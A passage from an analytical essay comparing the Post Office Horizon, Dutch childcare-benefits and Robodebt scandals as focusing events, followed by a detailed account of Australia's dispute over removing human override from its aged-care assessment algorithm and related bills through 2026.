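The timing was also unlucky, because within a few months the pandemic had displaced most other news. It may have dulled the public's interest in other disasters for longer. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 paper, uses a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes to compare interest in six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower in both later groups. But hurricanes differ so much in strength and in where they strike that six in each group is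 weak evidence that the pandemic was the cause. The largest surge of interest in any of the three scandals also came after the pandemic, in 2024, and concerned the British one.

### Warnings that officials handled one at a time

*Computer Weekly*, a British trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. The Post Office kept prosecuting for another six years. It maintained that an unexplained shortfall was the individual subpostmaster's problem, and many subpostmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had complained.

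The Dutch warnings were even more public. *Overlooking the obvious* (Van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) identifies three moments when officials could have changed course. From 2010, members of parliament, childcare associations and journalists objected to the treatment of parents who had used the agency Appelbloesem, which was under investigation for fraud. The parents had paid no contribution of their own, so the tax authority reclaimed all their benefits. Officials discussed the objections and decided that the law needed a better explanation. In 2014, another agency's customers were in the same position, and some uneasy tax officials proposed reclaiming only the parents' unpaid share. After talks with the ministry of social affairs, officials kept the rule because nobody wanted to suggest that childcare was free.

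In November 2016, the national ombudsman began to investigate the treatment of about 300 families, and the tax authority ran an internal inquiry at the same time. Both concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly and that the parents deserved compensation. But the authority's managers treated the matter as an isolated incident and kept reclaiming benefits from other families.

Van der Heijden and Kuipers explain this with Herbert Simon's idea of decision premises, the assumptions, unquestioned by staff, that an organization builds into its goals, job descriptions and reporting lines. An official whose unit exists to recover money and prevent fraud will tend to read a complaint about hardship as a request for clearer letters. The explanation is plausible, but they chose two Dutch scandals in which the inaction was already plain, and they present the result as theory building. They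 do not compare these agencies with others where a similar warning got through. Much of their evidence is testimony from officials who had reason to blame the structure for their own inaction.

In Australia the tribunal gave the clearest warning. Terry Carney, a law professor who then sat on it, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling freed one recipient of a debt but other recipients could not learn the reasoning behind it. The royal commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish social security rulings that raise important points of law.

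Other warnings reached senior officials in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. In July a director at the tax office asked the Department of Human Services for an assurance about its use of tax data, and told it to "cease and desist" until it had given one. That month the barrister Peter Hanks argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* records that the department's chief lawyer was in the audience and sent a summary to Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department.

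In each country, people reviewed individual cases and sometimes found in the complainant's favour, but the practice continued. These reviews even helped officials contain the problem, because each successful complaint closed a case.

### Slow harm and sudden exposure

The scandals fail Birkland's test of suddenness, and they also fail his requirement that officials and the public learn of an event together.

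DeLeo and colleagues apply that last criterion strictly. In their assessment of COVID-19 as a focusing event, the pandemic fails the criterion because American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the public did. Australian officials knew that Robodebt had a legal problem nearly two years before the public heard of the scheme. Fujitsu's engineers logged faults in Horizon for most of a decade before *Computer Weekly* wrote about it. The Dutch case is less clear, because parliament knew early on how harsh the repayment rule was, but not how officials investigated whole groups of parents.

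DeLeo and colleagues propose classifying events that do not fit Birkland's definition by how quickly the signs of a problem accumulate and how long its effects last. The signs of a hurricane accumulate quickly and its effects end soon, while those of COVID-19 accumulated quickly and its effects lasted. The signs of avian influenza accumulated slowly over several years, which gave American officials time to prepare, and they mostly used it to adjust existing arrangements. Horizon and the Dutch affair belong with avian influenza. Robodebt was as slow at first, but by Christmas 2016 letters were going out in their tens of thousands, and the signs were accumulating more as they do in an epidemic.

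The comparison fails because the signs were not equally visible to the public. Health authorities publish case counts, but no authority in these scandals published a count of the people it had wrongly accused. The signs of trouble were spread across complaint files, unpublished rulings and error logs. DeLeo and colleagues accept that a problem can shift abruptly from slow to rapid accumulation. In the three scandals, public knowledge of the harm made this shift, long after the harm itself.

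By the time attention peaked, the Post Office had stopped prosecuting nine years earlier. The Dutch government had abandoned its worst practices more than a year before, and the Australian government nearly three years before. With nothing left to stop, an alarmed public could demand compensation and ask who had known. DeLeo and colleagues point out that when a disaster is sudden, the officials responsible can claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Here the record of ignored warnings ruled out that excuse, so the inquiries spent much of their effort on who had known what, and when.

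The British sequence supports the point by DeLeo and colleagues that policy windows open as experience accumulates. A critical report by independent accountants in 2013, a BBC documentary in 2015, the High Court judgments in 2019 and the quashing of 39 convictions in April 2021 each brought a burst of coverage that faded. The television drama of January 2024 built on all of these events.

### What made people look

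Millions watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, which the British broadcaster ITV showed on four consecutive evenings from 1 January 2024. The drama disclosed little that the High Court had not established four years earlier, and a public inquiry had been hearing evidence for almost two years. But it told the story through a few likeable people, and within ten days the prime minister had promised a law to clear the convicted. Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event included a symbol that catches on, and the drama fits that better than anything in Birkland's stricter version.

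In the Netherlands, the parliamentary committee reported on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. It also replied formally to the committee that day (Eerste Kamer, *Toelichting Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021). Resigning was a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because an election was already due in March and Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next government. Even so, a government had fallen over the treatment of benefit claimants, and foreign newspapers that had ignored the affair now had to explain it.

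Australia had two such moments, neither complete. According to the Analysis & Policy Observatory's summary of the royal commission's report, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with it. In June 2020, after the government had abandoned the scheme, Scott Morrison apologised, as APRA records. He was then prime minister, and had earlier taken the original proposal forward as a minister. Interest might have ended there if Labor had not won the election of May 2022 after promising a royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia. Its public hearings ran from October 2022 to March 2023. The commissioner heard 115 witnesses and considered 1,092 submissions, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, and the government had to hand over more than 958,000 documents. Former ministers answered questions in public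 for days. In Kingdon's terms, the event came from the politics stream, since a new government had good reason to examine the conduct of the old one.

### The people who carried the issue

The affected subpostmasters had to find one another before they could act together. Alan Bates, who lost his branch in north Wales in 2003 after refusing to accept liability for shortfalls, called a meeting of subpostmasters in a Warwickshire village hall in November 2009. The group that formed there eventually brought 555 claimants to the High Court. They settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, but after legal costs most of them received about £20,000, far less than many had lost, so the settlement did not end their grievance.

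In the Netherlands, the lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that the tax authority had stopped the benefits of all the customers of an agency her husband ran. She first contested individual decisions and later supplied evidence to the ombudsman, to journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and to two members of parliament. These were Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialists and Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, a governing party. Omtzigt's persistence badly damaged his own side. James Arbuthnot, a Conservative, was in a similar position in Britain. He took up the subpostmasters' cause after his constituent Jo Hamilton came to him.

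The Australian campaign initially involved more amateurs. In the first weeks of 2017, people who had received letters compared them online under the slogan "Not My Debt". Victoria Legal Aid then looked for clients whose cases would put the legality of averaging before a judge. It sued on behalf of one, Madeleine Masterton, but the government reduced her debt to zero, which removed the need for a ruling. The lawyers then continued with Amato. Carney's term on the tribunal ended in 2017 and the government did not renew it, but he kept arguing in law journals that the scheme reversed the burden of proof. The Conversation credits the remedy to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid.

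These people resemble the norm entrepreneurs of Finnemore and Sikkink in most respects. They dramatized an issue, named it and found organizations to press it through. But few of them were promoting a norm of human authority over automated decisions. Bates and his fellow claimants wanted their money, their good names and an account of who had lied. Omtzigt wanted better legal protection for citizens and the documents that ministers were withholding. Carney argued that a department claiming a debt must prove it, a principle that long predates computers and applies equally to human officials.

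The name may have mattered more than the arguments. The department called its system the Online Compliance Intervention, but critics called it Robodebt, and the royal commission adopted their name. The Dutch name, *toeslagenaffaire*, refers only to benefits, and the British speak of the Post Office scandal about as often as of Horizon. The choice of name shaped what people took the problem to be, as it did in the campaign against female genital mutilation. In Australia, it drew attention to the automated system rather than to the Cabinet submission behind it.

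### What the Australian commissioner recommended

Catherine Holmes gave her report to the governor-general on 7 July 2023. Only two of its 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decision-making (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Thirteen concern government lawyers, six the preparation of budget proposals, five the tribunal and another five the Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints against the government. This emphasis reflects her account of the cause. Officials had obtained legal advice and left it in draft, so she wanted them to finish it or record why they had not. Ministers had approved a proposal in which the need for new legislation was hidden, so she wanted every budget proposal to state whether the law would have to change.

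In recommendation 17.1 she asked the government to "consider" a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Wherever a department automates decisions, she wrote, people should have a clear path to seek review, the department's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In 17.2 she asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

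Neither recommendation requires a human to make a decision or to approve one before it takes effect. Of the three forms of human authority, Holmes chose human review, which Robodebt's victims already had on paper. Her emphasis on a *clear* path to review was justified. According to UTS (2023), a university in Sydney, the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong. Her recommendation on debt recovery would also strengthen review by having staff suspend recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless a law expressly says otherwise.

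Holmes did ask for human decisions on one narrow point. Services Australia marks the files of people in difficult circumstances, and she found it unacceptable that software could let the marker lapse. She recommended that the agency remove any automatic expiry and that staff contact the person before removing the marker. Several other recommendations would bring more people into the service as helpers rather than decision-makers: more social workers, more face-to-face support, and consultation with frontline staff when managers design a scheme.

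Holmes's commentary went further than her recommendations. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her finding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Sources disagree about who wrote the report's best-known phrase, that a trustworthy system must have "human agency at its centre". IDM attributes it to Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner the commission had engaged as an expert, while iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* attributes it to the commission. If IDM is right, the line that readers remember as the verdict was a consultant's description of good design. Either way, Holmes did not make it a recommendation.

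She criticised people more harshly than software. She wrote that officials had gone to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and that she had found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal proceedings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concerns six people she referred to the commission.

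### What the Dutch committees blamed

The eight members of the 2020 committee came from eight parliamentary groups, from the far right to the Socialists, according to the speech its chairman gave when presenting the report (van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). They included a member of the prime minister's party and Leijten, who had helped to expose the affair. They had less than six months, and parliament had limited their inquiry to what ministers and top civil servants knew and did. Blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality were outside their remit, partly because the data protection authority had examined the use of nationality, so the report that brought down the government did not investigate the algorithm.

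The title, *Ongekend onrecht*, is hard to translate. One attempt is the DutchNews.nl headline *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). *Ongekend* also suggests something unrecognized, and the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag used it partly in that sense, because those at the top had taken so long to acknowledge the extent of the injustice.

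The Dutch parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state. Cabinet and parliament had passed very strict laws with no hardship clause. The ministry of finance had run the benefit as a mass process and treated mistakes as fraud. The administrative courts had for years upheld a harsh practice that the law did not require, and had neglected their duty to protect individuals. The inquiry also found that ministers had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete and incorrect answers. Because its mandate was to report findings, it did not issue a numbered list of remedies as the Australian inquiry did. It called on each branch to examine itself and told the cabinet to fix its record-keeping.

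A second parliamentary inquiry, under Michiel van Nispen, had more time and examined Dutch anti-fraud policy as a whole. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) summarizes the 500-page report. The committee did examine discrimination and found that several government services had recorded nationality as a risk factor, in breach of the rules on equal treatment. It blamed politicians and journalists for pushing one another into tougher measures after the Bulgarian fraud of 2013. It recommended wider access to legal aid, a budget of €100 million for the data protection authority and more support for members of parliament in making and checking laws. It also wanted officials to bring back the human touch in all their dealings with citizens. The committee warned that the patterns behind the affair persisted and that another scandal could happen at any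 moment.

The watchword of Dutch debate about the affair has been *menselijke maat*, literally "human measure", which English writers translate as "human touch" or "human dimension". It is more about proportionate treatment than about having a human involved. An official applies it by asking what a rule will do to the person in front of her and softening the rule if the result is absurd. The caseworkers who demanded €10,000 because of a €300 gap were human, but they had no power to soften the rule. A statute that reclaimed only the unpaid proportion would have spared parents the worst even if a computer had applied it.

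### What the British inquiry has asked for so far

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has led the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry since 2020. He heard evidence from 298 witnesses over 226 days and obtained about 274,000 documents. In July 2025 he published the first volume of his final report, which describes the victims' suffering through 17 individual accounts and covers compensation.

All 19 recommendations in the first volume of the Post Office Horizon inquiry's report concern redress. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, asked the government to define the "full and fair" compensation it had promised, pay for legal advice for claimants, compensate close relatives who had suffered serious harm, and set up a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for anyone wronged by public bodies. He also asked Fujitsu, the Post Office and the government to publish a programme of restorative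 justice, in which those who caused harm meet those who suffered it. Several recommendations strengthen the right to challenge a decision, for example by letting claimants speak before an independent panel, but these decisions are compensation offers made by people. None of the 19 concerns human review of a computer's output.

This fits what DeLeo and colleagues observed early in the COVID-19 response, when Congress passed eleven laws that relieved the effects of the pandemic but did little to prevent another. Relief is urgent and easy to agree on. Williams had good reason to put relief first, since victims were dying before they were paid.

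Williams has yet to publish his findings on causes. In November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry was still preparing the remaining volumes, which should cover the development of Horizon, the prosecutions, the culture of the Post Office and what senior managers there and at Fujitsu knew. Williams has said that these volumes are larger and more complex than he expected and that he will publish them together. Before he does, the rules require him to give everyone he criticizes a chance to respond.

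Until then, the court judgments are the closest thing to an official diagnosis. The High Court judge compared the Post Office's faith in Horizon to a belief that the earth is flat, and the Court of Appeal blamed the failure to investigate and disclose. Both criticised how people had behaved when they had evidence against the software. The one prominent British demand about computers concerned proof in court. Lawyers and computer scientists wanted to change the presumption that computers are reliable, under which courts had trusted Horizon's figures.

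### How a human in the loop came to stand for all of it

Engineers use "human in the loop" to describe a system that cannot act until a person has done something, which corresponds to a human decision or a human override. Holmes's report recommended review after the event, but when it was published, Raymond Sun of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills condensed it, in a comment that IDM quotes, to "There should have been a human in the loop", which would require a person to act beforehand. Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt* likewise presented the affair as a lesson in the harm of removing human intervention.

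In its formal response to the report, the Australian Government wrote of ensuring that "humans are put back at the centre of human services". It described this as one of the priorities it had taken to voters at the last election, which was held more than a year before Holmes finished her report. As the Multiple Streams Framework would lead one to expect, a proposal that was popular and easy to state was already in circulation, and the findings supplied a problem it could address. European law had also restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since well before any of the three scandals peaked, so lawyers elsewhere already had a legal category for them.

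The phrase was also useful to opponents of the old Australian government, who could use it as an accusation, and to officials, who could use it without naming a colleague. It gave people who study AI a case that ordinary readers understood. It also linked three affairs that had little else in common on the surface, although scholars have linked them on other grounds. Carney groups Robodebt with the Dutch affair as failures of accountability in automated welfare. Van der Heijden and Kuipers mention Robodebt as another instance of governments ignoring bad news, a comparison in which automation is irrelevant.

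Several Australian writers rejected the summary outright. Nataliya Ilyushina, an economist quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compared the scheme to giving a job to an underqualified employee, where the fault lies with the judgement of whoever assigned the work. An article by Paul Henman, included in Carney's survey of the research, is subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure" and borrows a former public service commission head's complaint that officials had become "overly responsive" to ministers. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) traces the scheme to a political culture in which the minister presented himself as a "welfare cop". Mulgan's *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024) puts lawfulness first, and its other lessons concern the independence, collaboration and accountability of the public service.

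These critics are right about where the scheme came from, but they can be too quick to dismiss the role of automation. Averaging was also unlawful when officials did it by hand, but it harmed far fewer people. Holmes called taking people out one key factor, and the jump from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 letters a week supports her. The popular summary is incomplete for Robodebt. It fits the Dutch affair badly and Horizon not at all, since people already decided the contested cases in both.

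In each case, the remedy that the diagnosis called for is left out. An unlawful policy calls for legal advice that ministers cannot avoid reading. Discrimination by nationality calls for a prohibition and someone to enforce it, and a harsh statute calls for a hardship clause. Where managers conceal evidence, courts need a duty of disclosure with penalties attached. A department could have an official review every computer decision and still have none of these remedies.

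## What Australia changed

Catherine Holmes asked the Australian government to consider a common legal framework for automation and a body to audit it (recommendations 17.1 and 17.2). The government had written neither into law by November 2025, when it launched a home-care system in which trained assessors cannot change the computer's result.

### A framework three years in preparation

The government replied to the royal commission in November 2023. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports a speech in which Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, said the government had accepted both recommendations. Acceptance committed it to little, because Holmes had only asked it to "consider" reform, and a minister could fairly claim to have done that by publishing a discussion paper.

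The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published a summary of the replies in August 2025. On 20 July 2026, three years after Holmes reported, the government announced that it would develop a framework as one of five priorities for AI safety. The Attorney-General was to lead this work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The following month, Kate Chaney MP complained in *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) that the government "talks a big game about never repeating Robodebt" but had no policy to prevent it.

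The Multiple Streams Framework predicts something like this. When attention peaked in July 2023, nobody in government had a draft law ready, and Holmes had set out an aim but no legislative text. The first public consultation opened sixteen months later, long after the hearings had ended.

In the meantime, automation continued under existing law. The department counts 46 Acts that already authorize automated decisions, each on its own terms. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, has tried to make new provisions more consistent by advising the departments that commission them, though its advice does not bind parliament. In November 2025 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) called it "good practice" to require that people be told when a system has made a decision about them. Under its firmer *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026),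 updated on 5 March, drafters expect a clause on automation to include transparency requirements and safeguards.

The guidance also explains that the Act typically treats a computer's decision as one made by a nominated person, usually the minister or the head of the department. This gives the public someone to hold responsible, which is part of the human-authority norm, but that person need not have seen the case.

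Parliament has passed one general rule that binds departments. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) explains that, under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, federal agencies and most larger businesses must disclose in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026 when they use a computer program and personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This should improve disclosure, which has been poor. In January 2026, iTnews reports, the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on how. The new disclosures will tell people that a program was involved, but people gain no right to have a human change the result.

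### How the home-care tool works

The home-care dispute began with a different royal commission, on aged care. Australia subsidizes care for older people who want to stay in their own homes, and in February 2021 the commission recommended that a single assessment process replace the two then in use. The health department built the Integrated Assessment Tool for this purpose, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law.

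An assessor visits or telephones the older person and records information about their health, mobility and circumstances. The assessor adds results from any of the tool's eleven clinical tests that seem useful. The software then uses one algorithm to set the funding classification and another to set the priority, which affects how long the person waits. An official called an assessment delegate issues the approval. Since 1 November 2025, neither the assessor nor the delegate has been able to replace a classification or priority they think is wrong.

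*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition on Change.org, describes how a reassessment cut funding for the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on the third of four levels under the old system, and the reassessment put them on the third of eight, with much less money. This is one person's account, and nobody has published a check of it.

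The department insists that the tool is rule-based and not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site. This matters very little for the question of human authority, because Robodebt was also a fixed formula, and the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions covers systems that calculate a payment by formula, as a Senate inquiry noted in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*.

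Assessors can type notes in free text, but the algorithms use only the answers that fit their categories. At a Senate hearing in 2026, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary of the department, said that using the notes in the algorithm was "not practical". The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person might use the funding the algorithm has already fixed. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care.

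Pocock also asked what the delegates were for if they could not override the tool. Atkinson called them "a point of check and balance" and said they made sure that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. The law requires a human decision, and Atkinson said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the record accurately represents the person.

The last of the three forms of human authority is human review. By the time of the hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13 per cent. This percentage is a poor guide to how often the tool misjudges people, because it covers only those who knew how to complain and whose reviews were finished.

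### How the override disappeared

Prototyping of the tool began in 2020. In a 2022 trial overseen by Flinders University, actors played older people and assessors could override the tool's result. From April 2023 the department ran a larger three-month trial and collected 22,002 assessments.

It then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. In their report, which is among the released papers, the consultants thought it prudent for such a system to run for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. They gave weight to the department's "flexibility" to keep a human making the final decision. They noted that their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to do without that human. They also found gaps in the data. Assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and understanding in the first half of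 the trial, and fewer than 3 per cent of the assessments included the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

The Senate hearing was told that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024, ten months after Holmes reported. The officials' quoted answers are less definite. Greg Pugh, the senior official present, dated the choice of an algorithm to that budget, but said of the override only that the decision to remove it was "made by government". In May 2025, the guide for assessors still said that they could accept or adjust the tool's results, as HelloCare reports. Either the people who wrote the guide did not know about the decision, or the government settled on an algorithm in 2024 and dropped the override later, which would have given ministers and officials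 even longer to absorb the royal commission's findings.

The department's internal plan was to send assessors a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the system started. The manual limited overrides to recommendations of residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and instructed assessors not to use them to move a person from one level of continuing home support to another. In talking points, officials called the change a clarification. Lauren Liao wrote in Aged Care Guide that the department had promised an override and removed it before the tool went live.

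### The case for a result nobody can change

Pugh told the senators that "the old system wasn't working". Human assessors had wide discretion, he said, so people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20 to 25 per cent of packages nationally were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions up to 60 per cent were. He also said that some people received more than they needed and that the old programme had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds.

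Two widows with the same arthritis should not receive different amounts of help because they live in different states, and many people would call that unfair for the same reason they object to an unaccountable computer. Needs can differ between jurisdictions, but differences in health alone seem unlikely to explain a gap between a quarter and 60 per cent. A minister with a limited budget also has good reason to fear that assessors, who meet the applicant and do not pay the bill, will tend to override in favour of more help.

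The argument supports a common scale, but it does not require banning departures from it. The department could let assessors override the result, require written reasons, and publish how often each region did so. It would then learn where assessors were using discretion too freely and which kinds of patient the algorithm handled badly. Under the present rules it cannot learn this from overrides, and officials at the hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

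An algorithm can also be consistent without being accurate, for example if it underrates everyone with a particular illness. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it had used to change the algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Until someone does, neither the department nor its critics can show whether assessors would do better.

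The second part of the defence is that humans remain involved because they supply the answers. "The IAT is only as strong as the information entered into it," Pugh said. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* recounts that when the press began to report harsh results, the department pointed to the assessors' inputs, and the independent member of parliament Monique Ryan said that it had missed the point. Under these rules, an assessor is responsible for a mistake in the inputs but can do nothing about a mistake in the weights. An assessor who is sure that a result is wrong may also be tempted to change the answers until it comes out right. There is no published evidence that assessors do this, but if they did, they would be using the discretion Pugh complained of in a way that nobody could audit.

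### "Robo aged care"

On 9 February 2026 Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in parliament whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Rae replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Within ten months he had made several concessions, but none granted the power to override the algorithm.

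In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation into the automated aged care assessments, and the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight essential, along with transparency and review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). HelloCare (2026) lists other critics: a society of geriatric doctors that called the tool "unsafe", assessors who had walked off the job, and an expert who had helped design the tool and described her reaction as "fury".

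In June the department allowed assessors to correct a wrong entry, which had previously required an appeal that could take 90 days. They still could not change a result that followed from correct entries.

The government has a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate. On 2 July 2026, against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, the Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, and Pocock backed the bill. iTnews reports that under the bill, classification tools "must operate to support, not replace, professional judgement" of the assessors. The bill would keep the algorithm, and an assessor who agreed with a result could approve it.

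Rae responded with a narrower procedure, announced in July, that let assessors refer to the department any result they believed was wrong. An official there can change the result, but that official works for the department that runs the tool and has not met the applicant. Chaney said the procedure covered only cases that were "clearly incorrect". The Senate returned to the subject with a motion in August.

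The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and made ten recommendations. One was that delegates should have the legal power to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the report, describes one complaint in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten or eleven months, although her family said she had considerable needs.

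Anderson also found that the department had complied with neither of Holmes's two recommendations. The public could not see how the tool, which he compared to a black box, turned answers into results, and no body monitored it. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report came out. Anderson welcomed that but did not yet know whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarizes The Guardian's coverage, adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That finding also weakens the case for letting assessors override the tool, because an override depends on the assessor's judgment.

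In his harshest remark, reported in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that officials had failed to understand important parts of the law they had designed, and perhaps still did not. Robodebt's designers had used a formula that the law did not allow. For home care, the government put the method into the Aged Care Rules 2025, and its officials cited the legislation as the reason nobody could depart from it. The government seems to have learned from Robodebt that an automated scheme needs a legal basis, but it then used that basis to stop people from overriding the method.

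### Chaney's general bill

On 7 September 2026, before Anderson reported, Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill that would cover the whole federal government, and Ryan seconded it. The bill grew out of Chaney's March 2026 policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney 2026), which argued for mandatory rules written into law. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill as what the royal commission had recommended, but the bill goes further than Holmes did.

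A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an independent database of parliamentary records, sets out its main provisions:

- Agencies could not automate a decision unlawfully and in general could not automate discretionary judgements, though the bill lists exceptions.
- They would have to assess the risks before they automated a decision covered by the bill.
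- They would have to tell people when a system had made a decision about them and give a meaningful explanation.
- High-risk systems would need a human override, and people would keep their existing avenues of review.
- A public register would list the systems in use, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman would have power to review and audit them.

Chaney's bill includes, in some form, the clear path to review, open business rules and auditing body that Holmes had asked for, and it adds the override. The aged-care dispute has since shifted the demand for human authority from after a decision is made to before it takes effect. The ban on automating discretionary judgements would go further by reserving those decisions for humans.

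Chaney does not oppose automation. She told the House that it can process routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people, and free public servants for complicated cases. She supports her bill with a survey of her constituents in Curtin, in which over 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with government automating decisions about them. Because she surveyed only her own electorate, this is weak evidence of what Australians in general think.

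The bill has not progressed since she introduced it. OPAX lists five other bills she has sponsored. The House has dropped four of them from its agenda, and the fifth is still pending. Without government support, the House will probably drop this bill too, although a government that has promised a framework might borrow from it.

### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

On 26 November, a Senate committee also supported letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee's interim report made 19 recommendations and called for an immediate change in the law, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary on the news site HeadTopics. Parliament then finished sitting for the year without passing the Senate's bill in the House, where the government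 decides what comes to a vote.

The government has offered a review route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of that year. "We have heard that the assessment system isn't always getting it right," Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said in a statement quoted by Orange City Life. In December 2026, assessors who disagreed with a result could correct the record or refer the case upwards, but the law still did not let them decide it themselves.

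### Two other systems

Welfare, where Robodebt began, provides some evidence to the contrary. Jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations can lose their payments, and for years software cancelled some of these payments automatically. Parliament changed the law to require officials to consider the person's circumstances, but nobody updated the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on this in August 2025, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025). Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that he found the cancellations unlawful. The government later set aside A$44 million to repair the scheme, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

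The government is moving the other way on disability support. A 2026 government bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that a minister could then automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, and that people would find them harder to challenge. The government proposed this while promising a framework for such decisions. Chaney's bill would generally prohibit them.

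### Australia on the five signs

The aged-care story supports two readings of what Robodebt achieved. One is that it changed nothing that mattered, because ministers who had the royal commission's report and had repeatedly condemned the scheme still removed the last person who could have corrected a computer's result. The other is that it did have an effect, because that removal became a national dispute within months and drew objections from parties ranging from the Greens to the Coalition, whose own government had run Robodebt.

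Families and doctors would have protested against lost funding even without Robodebt, so the protest alone is weak evidence of a norm. Robodebt's influence is easier to see in how critics argued. Ryan and Ruston both used it as an accusation, and Anderson judged a different department by Holmes's recommendations. Robodebt gave critics a shared example and a standard, but it did not constrain the people who designed the next system.

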